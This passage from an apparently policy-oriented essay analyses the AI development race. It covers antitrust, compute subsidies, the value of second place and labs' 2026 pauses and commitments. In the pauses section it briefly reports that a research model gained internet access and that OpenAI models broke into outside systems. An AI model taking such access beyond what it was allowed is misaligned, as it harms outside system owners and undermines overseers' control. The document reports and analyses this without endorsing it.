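The uncertainty has grown since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the new guidelines to protect collaboration on AI safety and security. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

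General antitrust protections for collaboration might not cover the labs that matter most. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, recommends protecting collaborations between companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for research. At their current revenue rates, Anthropic and OpenAI would together exceed the 25% limit unless their market was worth more than $600 billion a year.

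Congress is already considering a narrower exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks, such as hidden backdoors in a model. It would help labs with work they have already begun. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about attempts to copy their models. But an exemption limited to security would not clearly protect agreements to slow AI development generally or to divide profits.

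The main argument for a broader exemption is that guidelines cannot stop private lawsuits or cases brought by individual states. A lab that wants to cooperate might therefore stay out of an agreement even if the federal government approved of it.

The main objection is that labs could use safety as an excuse to raise prices or keep out newcomers. A safety standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would make second place more valuable by shutting out smaller competitors. In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about improper collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had said in March that the United States was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust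 Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). Someone worried about haste might find that constant overtaking concerning.

Felstead opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow one with conditions. He also observes that the legal problem would largely disappear if Congress required labs to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor agreements between competitors and protects companies that follow them. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Government supervision would make price-fixing harder to hide. However, this approach would require the government to want a slower race.

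Congress has exempted profit-sharing from antitrust law before. In 1970, it let newspapers in financial trouble pool their profits, reversing the effect of the Tucson decision. The exemption kept the *Citizen* alive for decades, but it could not create demand for a second paper among readers and advertisers, and the *Citizen* stopped printing in 2009.

### When cheaper compute buys safety

Compute is often the largest expense in building a new AI model, so governments could also support a trailing lab by making its compute cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a lab spends *y* on performance and *x* on safety, then

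*p* = *B*·*y*^β and *s* = *A*·*x*^α/*p*^θ.

Here *p* is the performance of a lab's system, and the lab's chance of winning is its share of all labs' total performance. *s* is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that it does not. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance increases.

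If a lab doubles both kinds of spending, *s* is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so it rises if θ is below α/β and falls if it is above. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute for identical labs likewise makes the race safer if safety keeps up with performance as labs grow, and more dangerous if it does not.

The table applies the model to two equally able labs in a winner-take-all race, where each lab's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. Performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute. With safety compute held fixed, doubling performance halves the odds of safety in the first column (θ = 1) and cuts them to a quarter in the second (θ = 2). *A* is 30 in the first column and 5 in the second, so that both start with almost the same risk. *B* and the full price of compute are both 1.

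| Policy | Chance of disaster, milder trade-off | Chance of disaster, steeper trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pay full price | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Both pay half price | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Only one pays half price | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| Only one pays 5% of full price | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Both pay full price, but the prize is split 60/40 | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the lab gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. But in this example, even a 95% discount has little effect. With the steeper trade-off, it only cancels out the harm that a smaller discount does. The last row adds a prize for the loser, which is not in the original model. In both columns, the 60/40 split reduces the danger far more than any of the discounts.

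When one lab is better than the other at turning compute into performance, which one to subsidise depends on θ. If θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker lab is better, because a lab that has fallen far behind neglects safety. If θ is moderately high, which Jensen and colleagues think more likely, subsidising the stronger lab is better, because it then faces less pressure from its rival. If θ is very high, an ordinary subsidy to either lab increases the risk of disaster.

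Subsidising the more careful lab can also backfire. It is the right choice if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their views differ only slightly, subsidising the less careful lab may do more good. When its rival gets ahead, a careless lab will cut safety work much more than a lab that is careful because it fears a disaster.

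These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so exceptions are possible. The model also assumes that better performance has no benefit apart from winning, and that labs cannot join or leave the race. Cheap compute could attract new labs, which would further weaken the case for making compute cheap.

### Public compute programmes

Existing public computing programmes are mostly for researchers and smaller companies. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives academics access to computers and AI models from government agencies and private companies. The UK's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. The EU gives startups and researchers time on its supercomputers through a network of "AI factories". The largest of these supercomputers,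 JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same kind of chip.

Leading labs use far more computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, more than 180 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but no lab near the front could rely on a machine of Isambard-AI's size to catch up. These programmes therefore add almost nothing to the value of second place. They probably affect the race mainly by training people and helping small companies, some of which may later become competitors.

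Larger projects could matter more. The US Department of Energy announced in 2025 that it would build a computer called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, mainly for science. The EU plans to support up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A European company with most of a gigafactory to itself might train a model not far behind the leaders. That would add a competitor from a region that now has few, but it would not reassure the labs already in second and third place.

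### Compute for a lab that has fallen behind

Supporters of guaranteed compute can argue that a trailing lab with enough chips has less need to gamble. The experiments only weakly support the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but a winner-take-all race does give a trailing lab a reason to gamble. However, the extra compute might also make the race closer, and therefore hastier.

Giving a trailing lab more compute can make it take fewer risks while making the leader take more. Suppose that the trailing lab has a 5% chance of winning with a well-understood method and a 20% chance with an untested one, so it chooses the untested one. The leader could raise its own chance from 80% to 83% by skipping safety work. Extra compute then gives the trailing lab a 30% chance with the well-understood method and 25% with the untested one, so it switches to the well-understood method. The leader's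 chance falls to 70%, and skipping safety work would now raise it to 77%. The highest added risk of disaster that the leader would accept rises from 3.6% to 9.1%.

If the prize is also split 60/40, the leader will accept only a 2.5% risk. Extra compute is therefore safer when the gap between the prizes is already small. A government that plans to narrow that gap and provide extra compute should narrow the gap first.

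Another way to avoid a close race is to reward a trailing lab for leaving it. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out. Such a deal between companies would be legally risky. Drug makers have paid competitors to delay cheaper versions of their medicines, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can break antitrust law. A government could instead offer compute to a lab for other work, such as medical research, if the lab stopped trying to build the most capable models.

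Governments could also attach safety conditions to compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a lab a discount in return for a certain level of safety. In the last section's example, skipping safety work was worth an expected $1.1 billion a year to a lab. If inspectors caught half of all violations in time to withdraw the discount, the discount would have to be worth at least $2.2 billion a year to remove the incentive to skip that work.

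The condition would have to cover all of a lab's work. Suppose a lab uses 5 of its 100 chips for safety research, and the government gives it 5 more that it may use only for safety. The lab could move its own 5 chips to capability research and still obey the rules, so the public would have paid to speed up capability research. To prevent this, the contract could require the lab to maintain its own safety spending and let inspectors check how it uses all its chips. Even then, the condition would bind only labs that need the discount. A leader with enough chips of its own could refuse the contract and rush more in response to a stronger rival.

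## What second place is worth in AI today, and how labs behave

Second place in AI is already worth nearly as much as first by the usual commercial measures. Anthropic's annual revenue rate is $81 billion and OpenAI's is about $70 billion, a split of about 54/46. This is slightly more even than the split of citations between rival structural biologists.

### Revenue and value by rank

The split of market value is similar, although the two companies have changed places. In February 2026, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before $110 billion of new investment (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), and Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic's next funding round valued it at $965 billion (Futurum Group, *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*), above OpenAI's most recent valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). In November, OpenAI reportedly raised money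 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic then went public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Split, first/second |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $840 billion | $380 billion | 69/31 |
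| June | $852 billion | $965 billion | 53/47 |
| November | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 55/45 |

The November figures are uncertain. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which would make the split 58/42. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann 2026) gives a market value of just over $1.3 trillion, apparently from a narrower count of shares, which would put the two companies almost level. Either way, OpenAI's value rose by about half between February and November while it was losing first place.

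Lower places are harder to value because those labs belong to companies with other businesses. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth $1.75 trillion when it listed in June, but that figure includes its rocket business. If their models fell behind, SpaceX would still have income from rockets and Google from search advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to rely on, so dropping to third could hurt them much more than it would hurt Google.

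First place also does not yet bring a profit, despite fast-growing revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. It lost $80.7 billion in the same six months (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and Stan attributes much of its loss for the year to a one-off charge. Today's investors are buying a share of gains they expect later.

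### How long a lead lasts

In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place on LMArena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced it the next day. Commercial leads last longer, but they also change hands. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" in June but warned that its lead could be fleeting.

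Followers are months behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Anthropic said in June that many competitors might match its Mythos model within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

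Prices also fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A lab that matches a rival's capability six months later can therefore expect to sell it for a little over a quarter of the original price.

This flattens the prize curve over several generations of models, because it keeps any one lead from turning into a lasting monopoly, but it steepens the curve within each generation. If customers kept buying the same amount of a capability while its price fell 13-fold a year, sellers would earn 72% of its lifetime revenue in the first six months, before a follower six months behind had anything to sell. For a follower three months behind, the figure is 47%. Customers buy more as prices fall, so the true shares are probably lower.

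Delay is expensive for a growing company even if it keeps its place. Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026)). If that was the second quarter of 2026, revenue in the first was about $4.8 billion. At that rate of growth, being a month late with everything would have cost Anthropic about $2.9 billion over the quarter. The gap between its revenue and OpenAI's is now about $2.75 billion a quarter, so a month's delay could cost as much as a quarter in second place. This estimate is an upper limit, since not all of the growth depended on new models, but it suggests that labs would have a reason to hurry even if second place were worth more.

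### Why the expected curve may be much steeper

Today's curve is fairly flat because a lab a few months behind still has a product that customers want. The same lag could matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. In Gan's calibration, a lab working at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from an automated programmer to an AI that surpasses human scientists, but only about three months for the second half. A lab three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. These durations are assumptions, but they show how the capability gap could become very large even if the lead stayed the same length in time.

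Researchers should be able to tell which curve investors expect from how the two companies' share prices move, but not from their relative values at one time. Those values would split 55/45 if the companies were certain to share the market in that proportion, or if one winner would take everything and Anthropic had a 55% chance of winning. In a winner-take-all contest, a breakthrough at one lab would lower the other's value, whereas in a shared market it might raise both by showing that the technology works. Stan reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, after which researchers could make this comparison.

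A lab maximising its expected winnings would count both curves. The weight each deserves depends on whether leading today helps a lab win later. Suppose again that cutting tests raises a lab's chance of leading next year by ten percentage points, which is worth $1.1 billion at today's revenue gap. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that far more capable AI will arrive and earn the winner $1 trillion a year more than the runner-up. The table shows how much cutting tests adds to the lab's expected winnings from this later contest.

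| How much leading next year raises the chance of winning later | Value of cutting tests, from the later contest |
|---|---|
| 5 points | $0.5 billion |
| 11 points | $1.1 billion |
| 50 points | $5 billion |

Leads have changed hands so often that the top row may be the most realistic for an ordinary product launch. If so, today's flat curve should affect the launch date more than the steep curve that may come later. The later curve should matter more for decisions about data centres and automated research, because their effects last longer. It should also matter more as AI takes over more of the research, so a lab could become hastier even if the present market stayed the same.

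### What the labs say they would do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, read it as evidence of a coordination problem, in which each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did.

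If the two men meant what they said, the situation differs from the winner-take-all case in the first worked example, where each lab skipped safety work whatever its rival did. That example becomes a coordination problem only when skipping the work adds between 16.7% and 20% to the risk of disaster. Below that range, a lab skips the work whatever its rival does, and above it, a lab always does the work. Within the range, a lab's choice depends on its rival's, so it needs proof of the rival's conduct more than it needs money.

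The labs risked nothing by making these statements, because nobody expected the condition to be met. The statements may also be self-interested. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, points out that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. That motive would not make their support insincere, since a company that gains from a common rule has more reason to obey it.

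Labs' written safety commitments also often depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy contained a similar exception.

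These clauses can deter a rival from being careless, though they also look like excuses to cut corners and may become that. In the worked example, under winner-take-all, a lab gains if it alone is careless but loses if its rival immediately does the same, so the threat of being matched gives it a reason to stay careful. This works only if the labs see each other's conduct accurately. A lab that wrongly concluded that its rival had dropped a safeguard could start the race that the clause might have prevented.

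Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Time*, the new policy provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think the company is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic now leads OpenAI in revenue and value, but its leaders judge whether the risk is great enough to justify a delay. The policy ties caution to being ahead, which makes less sense the closer second place is in value to first.

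OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a promise of the opposite kind, to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so outsiders could hardly enforce it, and OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's rise in 2026 by raising more money to compete.

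### Pauses and withheld models

Labs have nevertheless given up some time and sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, from the public over safety concerns (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). The company could evidently bear the loss, since its annualized revenue still reached $47 billion in May.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's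 safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short in alignment tests.

These decisions are better evidence of caution than the statements at Davos because they involved a sacrifice, though a modest one. The two pauses lasted about 25 days. If all of OpenAI's work had stopped for that long, its chance of winning against two equal rivals would have fallen from 33.3% to about 31.9% under Gan's contest formula. A successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, roughly a month after the planned release.

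OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Its models had broken into outside systems, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from 29 September that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins. If that is right, OpenAI became cautious once the harm was visible and fell partly on the company itself. That fits the theoretical models in which labs neglect shared hazards, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI would weigh a danger that had not yet appeared.

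### An agreed limit on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

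The proposal could raise the value of second place, though it never mentions it. A leader that reached the limit would have to wait there while it proved its safeguards. If the proof took three months and the follower was three months behind, the follower would reach the limit by the time the leader could move on. The leader would then gain very little by rushing to the limit.

The labs might instead race to pass the safety test. That would be useful if the test were demanding, because a lab would win by doing the safety work sooner. But if the test were easy to game, the first lab to game it would get the whole advantage. Kaplan's objection to perplexity therefore matters. A lab that kept its score low while making its models more capable in other ways would also pull ahead of everyone who followed the spirit of the agreement.

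### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no limit of this kind. It is a single page long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control:

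- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, laws might later make the steps compulsory. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

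The accord does not directly change what any company receives for finishing first or second. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Audits could still make the race safer by improving safety work, but in Gan's model faster racing would undo part of the gain. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

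An audit could affect payoffs indirectly. A lab might lose customers if a poor result leaked, and a board committee that knew of a danger would find it harder to plead ignorance in court. Both effects would penalise careless labs, whatever their rank, and would be stronger if the results were public.

### Why the labs hurry

Making second place more valuable would slow the labs only if the value of first place is what drives them. Several other motives could also explain their behaviour.

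Some of OpenAI's conduct suggests a concern with commercial rank. *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was trying in October to secure about $30 billion from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Yet Altman had said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That let Anthropic go first, which a company concerned only with rank would have tried to prevent. The delay was easier to accept because OpenAI could still raise money privately.

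Investors may be a separate source of pressure. Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that listing first could be decisive, since the market might not have room for two such large offerings. Anthropic later raised about $81 billion. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in early November, at a lower valuation than the $1.4 trillion it had sought. This looks like a penalty for being second, but investors were growing more worried about AI companies in general, and Altman says demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. A lab with heavy losses needs money soon, so a promised share of a rival's profits in ten years would do little to relieve this pressure unless the lab could borrow against the promise.

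Fear of careless rivals could make labs hurry even if every place were worth the same. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Alongside its forecast about Mythos, Anthropic warned that competitors might release equally powerful models without similar safeguards. The warning gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, but it also helps Anthropic's business by presenting its products as the safer choice, and outsiders cannot easily separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

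National rivalry would limit what any arrangement among American companies could achieve. Basu writes that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Amodei has rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A seven-month lead over Chinese developers is long enough for pauses of a few weeks, but not for the delays of several years that Gan's labs would choose if speed no longer helped them win.

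Personal ambition is the hardest motive to test, because leaders have reason to deny it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the goal was to improve the whole industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing" (CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026)). Many students in the Purdue experiment spent money to win a contest with no prize, so the founders of competing AI companies probably care about winning itself as well as the payoff.

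A lab can have several of these motives at once, and money can offset only part of the combined incentive. Suppose winning is worth 100 in profit to a lab, plus another 50 because it keeps the technology from a rival the lab distrusts. If the profit split changes from 100/0 to 60/40, the total gap between winning and losing shrinks from 150 to 70. The lab's gain from hurrying then falls by 53%, compared with 80% if it cared only about profit.

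### What observation cannot settle

OpenAI and Anthropic swapped ranks in 2026, which might seem to allow a test of how rank affects caution. The table uses their valuations at the time.

| 2026 | Lab | Place, of the two | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Second | Drops its promise to pause alone |
| April | Anthropic | Second | Withholds Mythos from the public |
| August | OpenAI | Second | Pauses some training for two weeks |
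| September | OpenAI | Second | Pauses its most advanced training and shelves a model |

The lab in second place loosened a safeguard once and held back three times. Rank alone explains little of this. The list contains only what companies announced or reporters discovered. A lab that shortened its tests by a week would probably not publicise it, so public records make labs look more cautious than they are.

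No policy has yet changed the prize curve for AI labs in a way that allows a comparison. Growth in Anthropic's business, rather than a policy, flattened the curve between February and June. During the same months, the models became more capable and more dangerous, and the government became more involved. Any of these changes could have made the labs more or less careful. They also affected all the leading American labs at about the same time, so none can serve as a comparison group for the others.

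A policy that reached some labs before others, such as an exchange of shares between two of them, would provide better evidence. Researchers would need to know, from before and after the change, how many weeks each lab took between the end of training and release, how long it gave outside evaluators with each model, and how much compute it used for safety research. Labs publish some of this for some models, but not consistently enough to show whether a change in the value of second place had made them slow down.
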